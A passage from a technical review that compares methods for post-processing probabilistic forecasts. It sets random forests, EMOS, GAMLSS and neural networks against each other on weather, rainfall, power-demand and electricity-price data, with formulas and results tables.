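These covariates are only loosely based on domain knowledge. Rasp and Lerch chose their candidates broadly by meteorological intuition, but an algorithm then decided which ones to use and how. The studies of rainfall in Tyrol tried a short list chosen by an expert, but neither Rasp and Lerch nor Schulz and Lerch did.

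### Where flexibility helped

The case for the forest looks stronger for wind speed in France. Across all stations taken together, even the smaller forest had a clearly lower CRPS than EMOS, although EMOS did better at Paris-Orly. Taillardat and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding a suitable family of distributions for wind speed. Even with the best of the four they tried, too many observations fell below the lowest forecast quantile.

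Other differences could have favoured the forest. EMOS used only three versions of the wind forecast, while the smaller forest also used deciles, skewness and the month. For each test month, Taillardat and colleagues trained the forests on the rest of the four years. For wind, they fitted EMOS to a moving window of the preceding year, so only the forests were trained on data from after the test month. Having less data did not put EMOS at a disadvantage, because they chose the one-year window that gave EMOS its best scores.

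The gust data also provide little evidence that assuming a fixed distribution family makes wind forecasts much worse. Schulz and Lerch tried truncated logistic, normal and extreme value distributions and found only small differences. They also tested isotonic distributional regression, which assumes no family and requires only that higher ensemble forecasts never make strong gusts less likely. With gust forecasts as its only covariates, it had a CRPS of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for EMOS. Its intervals were too narrow, covering 84% of gusts instead of about 90%.

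A forest can still be useful when several conditions have to coincide. Taillardat and colleagues describe a night at Melun with clear skies and snow on the ground, conditions in which air cools quickly. All the corrected forecasts had their peak near −4 °C, but the larger forest gave more weight to colder temperatures. The authors suggest that it had learned the combined effect of snowfall and radiation. In other cases, its forecast had two peaks, which a normal distribution cannot have. They acknowledge that single cases cannot show that one method is better than another.

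Rasp and Lerch tested more systematically when a flexible link helps. When the only covariates were the mean and standard deviation of the temperature forecasts, a nonlinear network did no better than a linear one. With all covariates and nine years of data, the nonlinear network had a CRPS of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the linear one. The most likely reason is that the right correction for sunshine or cloud differs between stations, which a single linear model for all stations cannot represent. Boosted EMOS, which fits a separate linear model for each station, can represent these differences and scored 0.80.

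### Networks that keep the family and learn the link

The best method for German temperatures used a normal distribution, like plain EMOS, but let a neural network determine its mean and standard deviation. Rasp and Lerch's network first computes a set of intermediate values from the covariates $x_j$,

$$
h_k=\max\Bigl(0,\;b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j\Bigr),
$$

and then combines them into the two parameters:

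$$
\mu=c_0+\sum_k c_k h_k,\qquad \sigma=d_0+\sum_k d_k h_k .
$$

Each $h_k$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. A sum of many of them can approximate almost any curve or interaction. Without the $h_k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would be linear in the covariates. Training adjusts all the coefficients in small steps to lower the average CRPS, using the closed-form CRPS of a normal distribution. Ten networks with different random starting values each forecast $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the final forecast uses the average of each.

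A single network serves all stations. It also learns two numbers for each station, called an embedding, and uses them as additional covariates. Stations with similar errors can get similar numbers, so the network can use data from one to correct forecasts for another. With nine years of data, the network has 24,116 parameters and 1.6 million training cases.

This network had a lower CRPS than the QRF when trained on one year of data (0.82 against 0.95) and on nine (0.78 against 0.81). Schulz and Lerch adapted it to gusts with a truncated logistic distribution, and it again had a lower CRPS than the forest (0.84 against 0.87). It was significantly better than the forest in 81% of combinations of station and forecast hour and significantly worse in 5%.

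A method with a fixed family can thus beat a QRF consistently, but the fixed family need not be the reason. Schulz and Lerch also trained a quantile network that used nearly the same covariates but assumed no family, modelling the quantiles with a flexible increasing curve. Its CRPS was also 0.84, and it and the fixed-family network were each significantly better than the other in slightly under half of the cases. A third network, which forecast the probabilities of 20 ranges of gust speed, scored 0.86. The shape of the distribution therefore mattered little for the CRPS once the network had learned how the forecast should depend on the covariates.

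In an early experiment by Rasp and Lerch, a network that predicted probabilities for temperature ranges did no better than the raw ensemble. They suggested that using a parametric family of distributions is an advantage when the family fits well. The later gust results suggest that the poor score came from that particular network rather than from the lack of a parametric family. Schulz and Lerch found that the choice of ranges was crucial, because narrow ranges of equal width gave physically implausible forecasts.

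The networks' lead over the forest depends heavily on the station embedding. The temperature network given each station's altitude and coordinates instead of the embedding had a CRPS of 0.86 when trained on nine years of data, worse than the QRF's 0.81. Both German studies found that a single forest for all stations was no better than separate forests. Separate models remained useful at stations with unusual errors. For gusts, a network did best at 162 of the 175 stations, and most of the other 13 were in mountains or on the coast.

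Two newer comparisons control the covariates more strictly, though neither includes a QRF. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) applied seven methods to the same solar power forecasts for seven Hungarian plants. Three assumed a censored normal distribution, and four estimated quantiles directly. All seven lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS by 11% to 15%, so the best was only about 4% better than the worst.

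Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, first fitted EMOS and three kinds of network using only the mean and standard deviation of the target forecasts, then fitted boosted EMOS and the same networks using more than 40 covariates. All the models used a normal distribution for temperature and a truncated normal for wind, so the comparison covers only the choice of covariates and how they are linked to the distribution's parameters. Some of the German test stations provided no training data. No method was best for every variable, group of stations and score.

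### One year of data or nine

The QRF also needed more than one year of training data to beat plain EMOS on the German temperatures. Trained on one year of data, it had a CRPS of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for plain EMOS, even though it used many more covariates. With nine years of data, it reached 0.81, while plain EMOS did not improve.

Plain EMOS stopped improving because it has only four coefficients per station. If its form were correct, its expected excess log score after one year would be less than 0.006 by the approximation $p/(2n)$, so more data could hardly reduce it. The remaining error comes mostly from the missing covariates and the form of the model. Boosted EMOS, which can use more than 70 coefficients, did benefit from nine years of data.

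Rasp and Lerch suggest that the forest did badly with one year of training data because it cannot forecast temperatures outside the range of that data. A rough calculation shows that this limit can explain only a small part of the poor performance. If 2015 and 2016 had similar weather, a station would have about two days in 2016 that were warmer or colder than every day in 2015. The forest's average CRPS was 0.14 °C higher after one year of training than after nine. For two days a year to cause this difference, the CRPS on each would have to be about 25 °C higher.

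Coarse leaves are a more plausible explanation. Observed temperature rises almost in a straight line with forecast temperature, and a tree can only approximate that line with steps. With one year of data and at least 10 days in each leaf, a tree has at most 36 leaves to cover the range from winter to summer. The leaves for the hottest and coldest days cover the widest ranges, so their forecasts are pulled towards milder temperatures. A simple remedy would be to have the forest predict the error of the ensemble mean instead of the temperature, so that the trees don't have to reproduce the line.

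### Physical and AI forecasts in 2026

Forecasters often have less than a year of suitable data. Weather services upgrade their models regularly, and an upgrade can change the errors that post-processing has to correct. When Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's physical and AI ensembles, the AI ensemble had been operational for only five months. They used wind speed forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations worldwide, from July to November 2025. For each forecast, they trained on the previous 60 days.

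One study compared EMOS, using a truncated normal distribution, with spline-based quantile regression. For each of 50 quantile levels, the spline method fits smooth functions of three ensemble percentiles, with a constraint that stops the quantiles from crossing. It assumes no distribution family for the outcome, as with a QRF, but unlike a forest it adds the effects of its covariates together and does not search for interactions.

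Neither raw ensemble scored better than a simple forecast made from the last 50 observations at the station. After either correction, both were significantly better than it up to 11 days ahead. Post-processing also removed most of the difference between the two weather models. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% higher than the physical ensemble's, but after EMOS the physical ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15.

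EMOS had a lower CRPS than quantile regression up to seven days ahead with both ensembles. The difference was significant only for the first three days with the physical ensemble and the first four with the AI ensemble. Kocsis and Baran conclude that EMOS was superior on most measures, especially at short lead times. Quantile regression did better on others:

| Measure | Better method |
|---|---|
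| CRPS, days 1–7 | EMOS |
| Pinball loss at 5% | Quantile regression, significantly on all days |
| Pinball loss at 95% | EMOS on the first days, quantile regression significantly after day 7 |
| Calibration | Quantile regression on all days |

The results at the 5% level suggest that the truncated normal has the wrong shape for light winds. Taillardat and colleagues had a similar problem with their transformed truncated normal, and in the gust study every model with a truncated logistic distribution had a lower tail that was too heavy. EMOS could still have the better CRPS at short lead times because the score covers the whole distribution, and an error near zero wind affects only a small part of it.

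Kocsis and Baran suggest that EMOS did well because it has few coefficients. Sixty days were enough to fit a separate EMOS model for each station. Quantile regression has many more coefficients, so they grouped the stations into 100 clusters and fitted one model to each. Each model then had about 5,500 cases on average but could not correct the errors of an individual station. This explanation fits the German temperature results, where plain EMOS improved from about 1.01 to 0.90 when each station had its own model.

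Sixty days of data from one station would probably be even less adequate for a QRF, but Kocsis and Baran did not test one. Forests are still used for related tasks, and *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) includes a QRF among its methods for correcting wind power forecasts. Fitting EMOS to the same 100 clusters as quantile regression, and training a QRF on each cluster, could show how much of EMOS's lead came from its distribution family and how much from local fitting.

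## Mountain rainfall: covariates chosen by experts against forests

Two studies of summer rain in Tyrol, in the Austrian Alps, compared forests with regression models, and the earlier one also tested a short list of covariates chosen by experts against automatic selection. The terrain makes rain there hard to forecast, and the weather model used in both studies has grid cells of about 50 by 50 km, too coarse to represent single valleys. Plain EMOS works less well in mountains than on flat land, which leaves more for other covariates to explain.

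### The data and the four models

Schlosser and colleagues had daily rainfall totals from 95 stations for every July from 1985 to 2012, and matching next-day forecasts from an 11-run American ensemble. All the forecasts came from one fixed version of the weather model, so upgrades could not change its errors. The 80 candidate covariates were derived from 14 basic variables, such as rain, sunshine, pressure and temperature at several heights. They included ensemble means, spreads and extremes, and six-hour totals for rain.

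They fitted four models separately at each station:

| Model | Covariates | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Mean and spread of the rain forecasts | Linear |
| Expert GAMLSS | 8 terms for the location, 5 for the scale | Smooth curves and one joint effect in each equation |
| Boosted GAMLSS | Automatic selection from all 80 | Smooth curves, no joint effects |
| Distributional forest | Automatic selection from all 80 | Trees |

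In the expert model, the location depends on eight terms: the mean and maximum of the rain forecasts, sunshine, water vapour, condensed water in the air, the day's pressure range, the temperature difference between two heights (which indicates how unstable the air is), and the joint effect for afternoon thunderstorms. The scale depends on the spreads of the rain, sunshine and condensed-water forecasts, the same temperature difference, and a second thunderstorm term. The terms are the same at all 95 stations, and only the fitted curves differ.

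All four models forecast a normal distribution censored at zero. The study therefore compares covariates and links, while the distribution family stays the same.

### How a distributional forest makes a forecast

A distributional forest grows its trees by looking for changes in the parameters of a distribution family. In each group of days, the algorithm fits one distribution by maximum likelihood. It then calculates, for each day, how fast that day's log-likelihood would rise if a parameter increased slightly. These slopes add up to zero over the group because the fit maximizes the likelihood. If they tend to be positive for high values of some covariate and negative for low values, the parameter should differ between the two sets of days.

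The two clinic desks that the ordinary splitting rule failed to separate show how this works. Patients waited 28, 30 and 32 minutes at one desk and 10, 30 and 50 at the other. A normal distribution fitted to all six waits has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 11.6. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, the slope for $\mu$ is $z/\sigma$, and the slope for $\log\sigma$ is $z^2-1$. The slopes for the mean add up to zero at each desk, but those for the spread add up to −2.9 at the first and +2.9 at the second, so the desk is a promising covariate for a split.

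The algorithm chooses the covariate with a permutation test, which compares the observed association with those obtained by shuffling the covariate's values among the days. It splits on the covariate with the strongest association, at the cut where the slopes on the two sides differ most. Schlosser and colleagues grew 100 trees per station, each on a random subsample of days. They did not split groups of fewer than 50 days, and they required at least 20 days in every leaf. Each split considered a third of the covariates, which Schlosser, Stauffer and Zeileis round to 27 in the data set's manual, *Precipitation Observations and NWP Forecasts from GEFS*.

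The forest weights $w_i(x)$ have the same formula as in a QRF. The difference is in the last step. A QRF uses the weighted outcomes themselves as the forecast, while a distributional forest fits its family to them:

$$
\hat\theta(x)=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i w_i(x)\,\log f_\theta(y_i).
$$

For the censored normal, $f_\theta(y)$ is the normal density on a wet day and the probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ on a dry one. With an uncensored normal, the solution is the weighted mean and standard deviation. In the earlier clinic example with three trees, these are 7.44 and 4.22 minutes. Under the fitted normal, a wait of more than 20 minutes has a probability of about 0.15%, compared with zero under the QRF. The normal also spreads out the probability that the QRF concentrates at 5 and 8 minutes.

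### Results at Axams and across Tyrol

Schlosser and colleagues studied Axams, a station near Innsbruck, in most detail. They divided the 28 years at random into seven groups of four and tested each model on each group after training it on the other 24 years. They repeated this with ten different divisions. Because they held out whole years, the models could not benefit from training on the days just before and after a test day.

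Both GAMLSS versions had a CRPS about 4% lower than that of EMOS, and the distributional forest's was about 5.5% lower. The expert's list thus did about as well as boosting at this station. The forest's CRPS was about 1.6% lower than that of either GAMLSS version.

In some runs the software could not fit the expert model, and the comparison left it out. The replication code, *demo/RainTyrol.R*, averages each model's CRPS over whichever test groups have a result. If a fit failed, the code would therefore average the scores of the expert model and EMOS over different sets of years, and some years may have been easier to forecast.

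For all 95 stations, Schlosser and colleagues trained the models on 1985–2008 and tested them on 2009–2012. The distributional forest again improved on EMOS by slightly more than the two GAMLSS versions did. At most stations it matched or beat the best of the other three models, counting CRPS differences of up to 0.005 as ties. Of the three complex models, the expert model differed most from the others, performing better or worse depending on the station. It did particularly well in East Tyrol, south of the main Alpine ridge. Plain EMOS was best at a few stations in the north-east.

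The small sample, only 744 training days per station, may help explain why EMOS can win. If each of the expert model's 13 terms used the equivalent of four parameters, the model would have 54 parameters including two intercepts, and the approximation $p/(2n)$ would give an expected excess log score of 0.036 from estimation alone. For EMOS, which has four coefficients, it gives 0.003. Where the extra covariates explain little, they may not make up for this difference.

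The choice of distribution family seems to have mattered little. At 15 stations, Schlosser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a censored logistic distribution and with a two-part model that treats the chance of rain separately from the amount, and the results were similar. However, they fitted the models to rainfall raised to the power 1/1.6, and the scores appear to use the same scale. On this scale, the step from 10 to 40 mm is only 1.4 times as large as the step from 0 to 10 mm, so errors on days of very heavy rain count for less than they would in millimetres.

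### Forests of regressions

The 2019 version of the comparison had no QRF. Muschinski, Mayr and colleagues (2023), in *Robust weather-adaptive post-processing using model output statistics random forests*, added one on the same data, together with a new method that they call a MOS forest. (MOS, or model output statistics, is the older regression method that EMOS extends to ensembles.) They start with a simple regression,

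$$
\mu=\beta_0+\beta_1 m,\qquad \log\sigma=\gamma_0,
$$

where $m$ is the mean of the transformed rain forecasts, and the family is again the censored normal. The trees then split the days wherever the three coefficients change. To make a forecast, the method fits the regression to all training days, weighted by the forest weights for the new day.

A distributional forest needs many splits just to capture that more rain falls when the ensemble predicts more. The regression in a MOS forest already contains that relationship, so its splits can separate kinds of weather in which the ensemble makes different errors. If the regression had only intercepts, the method would reduce to a distributional forest.

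A single tree for Axams shows how much the correction can vary. One of its eight leaves holds 210 cooler days, with $\beta_0=-1.59$, $\beta_1=1.15$ and $\gamma_0=0.22$. Another holds 150 warm days with little condensed water in the air and close agreement between the ensemble runs, with $\beta_0=-8.16$, $\beta_1=2.59$ and $\gamma_0=1.09$. When the ensemble predicts about 3 mm ($m=2$), the first regression gives a 28% chance of a dry day and the second gives 84%. Such corrections are necessary because the ensemble predicts light rain far too often. Muschinski and colleagues report in *Responses to Reviewer 1* (2023) that 42% of the observations were dry but only 0.7% of the ensemble means were zero.

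The table compares the three forests with EMOS. The column for Axams uses cross-validation, and the others use 2009–2012 as the test period.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Axams | All stations, 24 years of training | All stations, 3 years of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS forest | Family and regression on forecast rain | More than 7% better | Never worse; over 5% better at three quarters of stations | Still significantly better |
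| Distributional forest | Family | About 6% better | Up to 5% worse at some stations | Nearly always worse, by 10% at the median |
| QRF | Neither | About 6% better | Worse at nearly a quarter of stations | Worse at about half of stations |

With 24 years of training data, the MOS forest had the lowest CRPS at 56 stations, the QRF at 31 and the distributional forest at 8. All three forests overestimated the probability of heavy rain, but the MOS forest did so the least.

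Muschinski and colleagues did not include the expert GAMLSS, but the two studies used the same data, EMOS reference and cross-validation method at Axams, so the models can be compared by their improvement over EMOS. The QRF seems to have done better at this station than the parametric model with expert-chosen covariates, improving on EMOS by about 6% against 4%. The distributional forest's result differed by only about half a percentage point between the studies, so their different random cross-validation splits probably don't explain the gap.

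The new study also provides evidence about the choice of distributional family, which the earlier one held fixed. The QRF and the distributional forest used the same 80 covariates and did equally well at Axams, so assuming a censored normal brought no visible benefit there, although adding the regression did. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the family, because the QRF also splits by a different rule and had a minimum leaf size of 10 instead of 20.

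### Why three years were too few for two of the forests

With three years of training data, each station has only 93 July days. The distributional forest did worse than the QRF with this little data, even though it has to estimate only two parameters from its weighted outcomes, which might be expected to help.

A likely reason is that Muschinski and colleagues kept the same minimum sizes throughout. Each leaf of a distributional tree had to contain at least 20 days, so a tree grown on all 93 days could have at most four leaves, and a tree grown on a subsample even fewer. With four leaves, a tree has three splits, so it can use at most three of the 80 covariates and can represent the increase in observed rain with forecast rain only in coarse steps. The QRF's minimum of 10 days per leaf allowed up to nine leaves. Tuning the minimum sizes for the smaller sample might have helped both methods.

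The MOS forest had the same minimum sizes as the distributional forest, but they were less of a problem for it because even a tree without any splits would still contain the regression on forecast rain, which provides most of the information in EMOS. The weighted fit also worked a little better than averaging the coefficients of the individual trees with three years of data, though the two worked equally well with 24.

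This is the clearest benefit of subject knowledge in either study, and it required knowing only that observed rain rises roughly linearly with forecast rain. A new station, or an old one after a weather model upgrade, may have only a few summers of usable data.

### What the expert's list added

Schlosser and colleagues measured the importance of each covariate at Axams by shuffling its values and recording how much the forest's CRPS worsened. Forecasts of rain and condensed water ranked highest, and both are in the expert model, so the expert evidently knew which variables matter. But these forecasts appeared in many versions, such as afternoon means, daily maxima and spreads. It is hard to know in advance which combination will work best at a given station, and the forest could use a different one at each.

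Preparing the 80 candidate covariates took meteorological knowledge, so when Schlosser and colleagues describe the forest as needing none to specify, that is true only of how it selects among them. Somebody had to know that instability and stored energy produce thunderstorms, that afternoon rain deserves its own covariate, and which power of rainfall to use. The forests received all of these covariates, so the test compares two ways of using a well-prepared list and can't show how a QRF would do with raw model output.

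Forecasters also combine the two approaches in other ways. *Radar Maxima* (2025) describes a system for heavy rain that uses significance tests to select from about 400 candidate covariates. Most of those selected derive from the weather model's rain forecast. In *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), experts chose the weather variables, and a neural network learns how they relate to rainfall.

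### How far to trust four summers

The 2009–2012 test period has only 123 days per station, with one day missing. If the daily difference in CRPS between two models has a standard deviation of 20% of the average CRPS, the standard error of the average difference is $20\%/\sqrt{123}\approx1.8\%$, which is larger than the forest's 1.6% lead over the GAMLSS models at Axams. Cross-validation over all 28 years would reduce the standard error to about 0.7%. Repeating the cross-validation ten times does not reduce it much further, because every repetition uses the same 28 summers.

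The 95 stations are weaker evidence than 95 independent ones would be, because neighbouring stations share their weather. A run of summers that happens to suit one model can make it look best across a whole valley, which may partly explain the expert model's success in East Tyrol. Schlosser and colleagues cross-validated the models at 14 further stations, including three in East Tyrol where the expert model had been best in 2009–2012. Some of the differences evened out, and the distributional forest typically did at least as well as the best other model at most stations, including these three. Some narrowing of the differences was to be expected, because a model is more likely than average to have been lucky at a station where it has just won. Schlosser and colleagues also suggest a physical explanation, that East Tyrol has a different climate and that its rain in those four summers fitted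 the expert model's additive effects unusually well.

The QRF's wins in 2009–2012 were mostly in the higher terrain to the west and near the main Alpine ridge, where Muschinski and colleagues suggest that the censored normal distribution fits less well. If so, assuming no distribution family would be a real advantage there. But they cross-validated only at Axams, so this pattern calls for the same caution as the expert model's lead in East Tyrol, since both rest on the same four summers.

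## Outcomes beyond the range of the training data

Some of the most costly outcomes, such as a record electricity price, have no precedent. A QRF can fail on them in two ways, which need different fixes. It assigns no probability to outcomes above the largest one in its training data, and its forecast stays constant once a covariate moves past its training range.

### The highest outcome on record

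The highest hourly price in the British day-ahead electricity market was £260 per megawatt-hour in 2023, £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025. A forest trained only on 2023 would have given zero probability to any price above £260. Training on more data raises this limit but does not remove it. If outcomes are exchangeable, the next one exceeds all $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, or about once a year for daily forecasts trained on one year of data. The limit for a particular forecast is usually lower still, because the forest gives weight only to outcomes that share a leaf with the new case.

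Occasionally missing an outcome beyond the training range hardly changes the average CRPS, but it can matter a great deal for decisions. *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema* (Yu and Tang, 2025) describes a North American guideline that allows power grids an average of 0.1 supply shortages a year, or a probability of about 0.00027 per day. To meet it, an operator needs the 0.9997 quantile of daily peak demand. Ten years of records would contain only about one peak above that level.

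### A trend that continues

Suppose that a growing town's peak demand on winter days averages 105 megawatts in the first year of records and rises by 5 megawatts a year, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 3 megawatts. In year 10, the last year of the training data, the average is 150 megawatts. If the year is the only covariate, every later year falls in the same leaves as year 10, because the trees have no cuts beyond it. The forest therefore forecasts an average of 150 megawatts for all those years.

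| Year | True average | Forest's average | Expected CRPS of the forest | Expected CRPS of the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 155 | 150 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 175 | 150 | 23.3 | 1.7 |

A longer tail would not help, because 175 is more than eight standard deviations above the forest's average. A conformal correction would also be unreliable, because a case from beyond the training range is not exchangeable with the held-out cases.

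Differencing solves the problem in this example. The forecaster trains the forest on the difference between each day's peak and the previous winter's average. That difference has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 every year, so past differences are representative of next year's. Adding the forecast difference to last winter's average gives the right distribution for year 11. To forecast five years ahead, the forecaster would need five-year differences, and a ten-year record contains only five winters of those.

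If demand grows by 5% a year instead, the differences grow too, and a forest trained on them again forecasts too low. Dividing by last winter's average solves this, because the ratio stays near 1.05. Rescaling also works when the spread grows with the level. Both methods require the changes or ratios to have a stable distribution, which the forecaster has to judge. Neither lets a forest predict how demand will respond to the first 40 °C day in a town where the record is 35 °C. A straight line can be extended to 40 °C, but its forecast may be wrong. If the town stops growing after year 10, the forest is right and the line is 25 megawatts too high by year 15.

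### Extending the tail with a formula

To forecast outcomes above the record, a forecaster needs an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory supplies one. For most common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022), in *Extremal Random Forests*, use it to calculate an extreme quantile at level $\tau$ from a moderate one at level $\tau_0$:

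$$
Q_x(\tau)\approx Q_x(\tau_0)+\sigma\,\frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi},\qquad r=\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}.
$$

Exceeding the extreme quantile is $r$ times as rare as exceeding the moderate one. The scale $\sigma$ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. Both can depend on the covariates $x$. The tail is heavy when $\xi$ is positive, exponential when $\xi=0$, and has a finite upper limit when $\xi$ is negative. When $\xi=0$, the second term becomes $\sigma\log r$.

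Suppose the 0.9 quantile of an electricity price is £120 and $\sigma$ is £20. The extreme quantiles then depend heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | 0.999 quantile | 0.999999 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | £180 | £210 |
| 0 | £212 | £350 |
| 0.2 | £271 | £1,020 |
| 0.5 | £480 | £12,729 |

The shape parameter $\xi$ is hard to estimate. With 100 outcomes above the threshold and a true $\xi$ of 0.2, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.12, so an estimate of 0 or 0.4 would not be unusual.

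A parametric tail therefore improves on a forest only if its shape is roughly right. For the 0.999 quantile, a forest with 200 relevant past prices would forecast the largest of them, while a parametric tail with $\xi=0.5$ would forecast £480. If the true tail is exponential, the largest price would be about £180. The forest's expected pinball loss would then be £0.05 higher than that of the true quantile, and the parametric tail's would be £0.25 higher. If the true shape is 0.5, £480 is correct and the largest price would be about £260, which would make the forest's expected loss £0.27 higher than the parametric tail's.

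### The peak-demand study

Yu and Tang compared a QRF with a method that assumes the correct tail. They work with block maxima, such as the highest demand of each day. If a block contains many observations, its maximum approximately follows a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, with quantiles

$$
F^{-1}(\alpha)=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(-\log\alpha)^{-\xi}-1\right].
$$

One forest method grows 50 trees, choosing the splits that most improve the log score of a fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. For a new case, it averages the location $\mu$, scale and shape from the leaves where the case lands, and forecasts with the GEV distribution they define rather than with the past outcomes themselves.

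They simulated 1,000 outcomes from GEV distributions whose three parameters follow cosine curves in a single covariate $x$ between 0 and $\pi$. The shape varies between −0.3 and 0.3, which makes the true extremes very different from one value of $x$ to another:

| Covariate | Shape | 0.5 quantile | 0.999 quantile | 0.999999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0.3 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 229 |
| $x=0.55$ | −0.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

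The GEV trees' estimates were closer to the true quantiles than the QRF's at every level tested. At 0.5, the QRF's estimates followed the right curve but were much noisier. At 0.999 and 0.999999, they were far from the true quantiles, while the GEV trees' estimates stayed much closer. The QRF could not have estimated the 0.999999 quantile accurately from 1,000 training outcomes. The expected number of outcomes above their own 0.999 quantiles is one, and the expected number above their own 0.999999 quantiles is only 0.001.

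Yu and Tang drew the data from the same family of distributions that their method fits, so the experiment shows how fitting the correct family can help. It does not test how well the method performs when the fitted family has the wrong tail.

They also fitted a GAMLSS model with smooth curves for all three parameters. Its CRPS was 0.719, compared with 0.677 for the GEV trees. They seem to have calculated both scores on the 1,000 cases used for fitting. If the covariate is evenly spread, even the true distribution has an expected CRPS of about 0.73 here, so the trees probably scored lower partly by fitting noise. In the paper's application to a large American power grid, however, GAMLSS did not converge with any combination of covariates they tried, so it could not be used there.

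### British electricity prices in 2025

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, November 2026) shows an opposite effect of the forest's dependence on past outcomes. The study forecasts hourly prices in the British day-ahead auction, with models developed on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on all 8,759 hours of 2025. Every forecast used only information available at 9:20 a.m. on the day before delivery, when the auction closes. The covariates included forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, gas and carbon prices, spare generating capacity and recent auction prices.

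They compared these methods:

- The historical benchmark uses the past year's prices at the same hour of the day.
- Linear quantile regression fits a separate model for each hour and quantile level.
- LEAR, a standard benchmark for electricity prices, is a linear regression on many past prices and a few forecasts, with a lasso penalty. Quantile regression turns its point forecasts into a distribution.
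- The QRF has 500 trees, a leaf size of 5 and 34 covariates, and trains on the latest 364 days.
- The neural network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads the previous day's prices in order and then forecasts all 24 hours of the next day. It trains on the latest 728 days.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan refitted all the models weekly except the historical benchmark, which they updated daily. They approximated the CRPS from each model's forecasts of 11 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The last two rows of the table show combinations of models.

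| Method | CRPS (£) | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width (£) | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical benchmark | 15.55 | 86.4% | 92.7 | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 36.8 | 8% |
| LEAR | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 6% |
| QRF | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 71% |
| LSTM | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 12% |
| LSTM and QRF | 5.23 | 89.3% | 32.8 | 65% |
| LSTM, QRF and LEAR | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 65% |

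The LSTM's CRPS was 4.4% lower than the forest's, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.19$). In the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200, the forest's intervals covered about 37 of the prices and the LSTM's covered 6. For negative prices, the LSTM's intervals covered 87% and the forest's covered 70%.

A forest does well on spikes like those in its training data because it stores them. Suppose a past spike shares a leaf with four ordinary prices, so it has a weight of one fifth in that tree. If the new hour falls in such a leaf with the spike in more than a quarter of the trees, the spike's forest weight exceeds 5%, and the forecast's 95% quantile is at least as high as the spike. A network fits a smooth function to many ordinary hours and a few spikes, so its upper quantiles tend to stay near typical levels. However, the forest's quantiles cannot exceed the highest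 price in its training data, so they were all too low when prices first rose above the previous record.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan offer this as a plausible explanation, but their study does not isolate it. The forest and the network had different training windows and somewhat different covariates, and they relied on different information. Removing the wind forecasts worsened average pinball loss by 38% for the forest and 19% for the network, while removing gas prices worsened it by 2% for the forest and 20% for the network. None of the models assumes a distribution family, so the study does not show how a parametric tail would have performed.

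### Recalibrating or combining the forecasts

Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried two ways to improve the network's intervals. The first, a conformal correction based on the forecast errors of the latest 60 days, raised average coverage from 89.5% to 90.0%, but coverage above £200 rose only from 12% to 19%. The correction moves the upper limit by the same amount at every hour, so it cannot widen the interval just for the hours when a spike is likely. The intervals became 5% wider on average, and their interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, got slightly worse.

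The second was to combine models. A separate linear regression for each quantile level, fitted to earlier forecasts, set the weight on each model's quantile. The regressions gave the network more weight in the centre of the distribution and the forest more in both tails. Combining the two reduced the CRPS to 5.23, and adding LEAR reduced it to 5.14, significantly lower than that of any single model. Coverage above £200 was 65%, although the intervals were hardly wider than the network's. Adding LEAR improved only the centre of the forecast and did not change coverage of the spikes.

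### Why the spikes alone are a poor test

The coverage figures for the 52 spikes are not a fair test of the network. A calibrated 95% quantile should be too low in 5% of hours, or about 438 hours of the test year. If nothing known the day before distinguished the 52 spikes from other hours, a perfect forecaster would miss all of them. A forecaster who set every upper limit at £700 would cover them all, but the intervals would be useless. Judging forecasts only on the extremes that occurred rewards exaggerated warnings, because it ignores false alarms. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a paper by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues that calls this problem the forecaster's dilemma. They fixed the £200 threshold before looking at the test data, which prevents them from picking a convenient one but does not solve the problem, since nobody knows beforehand which hours will exceed it.

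A sounder test scores all hours at a high quantile. At the 95% level, the average pinball loss was £1.22 for the forest, £1.39 for the network and £1.15 for the combination of all three models. The forest still beats the network, but the gap is much smaller than that between 71% and 12%, and the study reports no significance test for it. The spikes also cluster, with 13 hours above £150 in the first week or so of January alone, so the 52 hours represent far fewer than 52 independent events.

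Forecasters can also select cases using information available in advance. In 2023 and 2024, 40% of prices exceeded £150 when forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar power was at least 30 gigawatts. Comparing the models' coverage in such hours would be fair.

A third option is a CRPS that gives more weight to high values:

$$
\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz .
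$$

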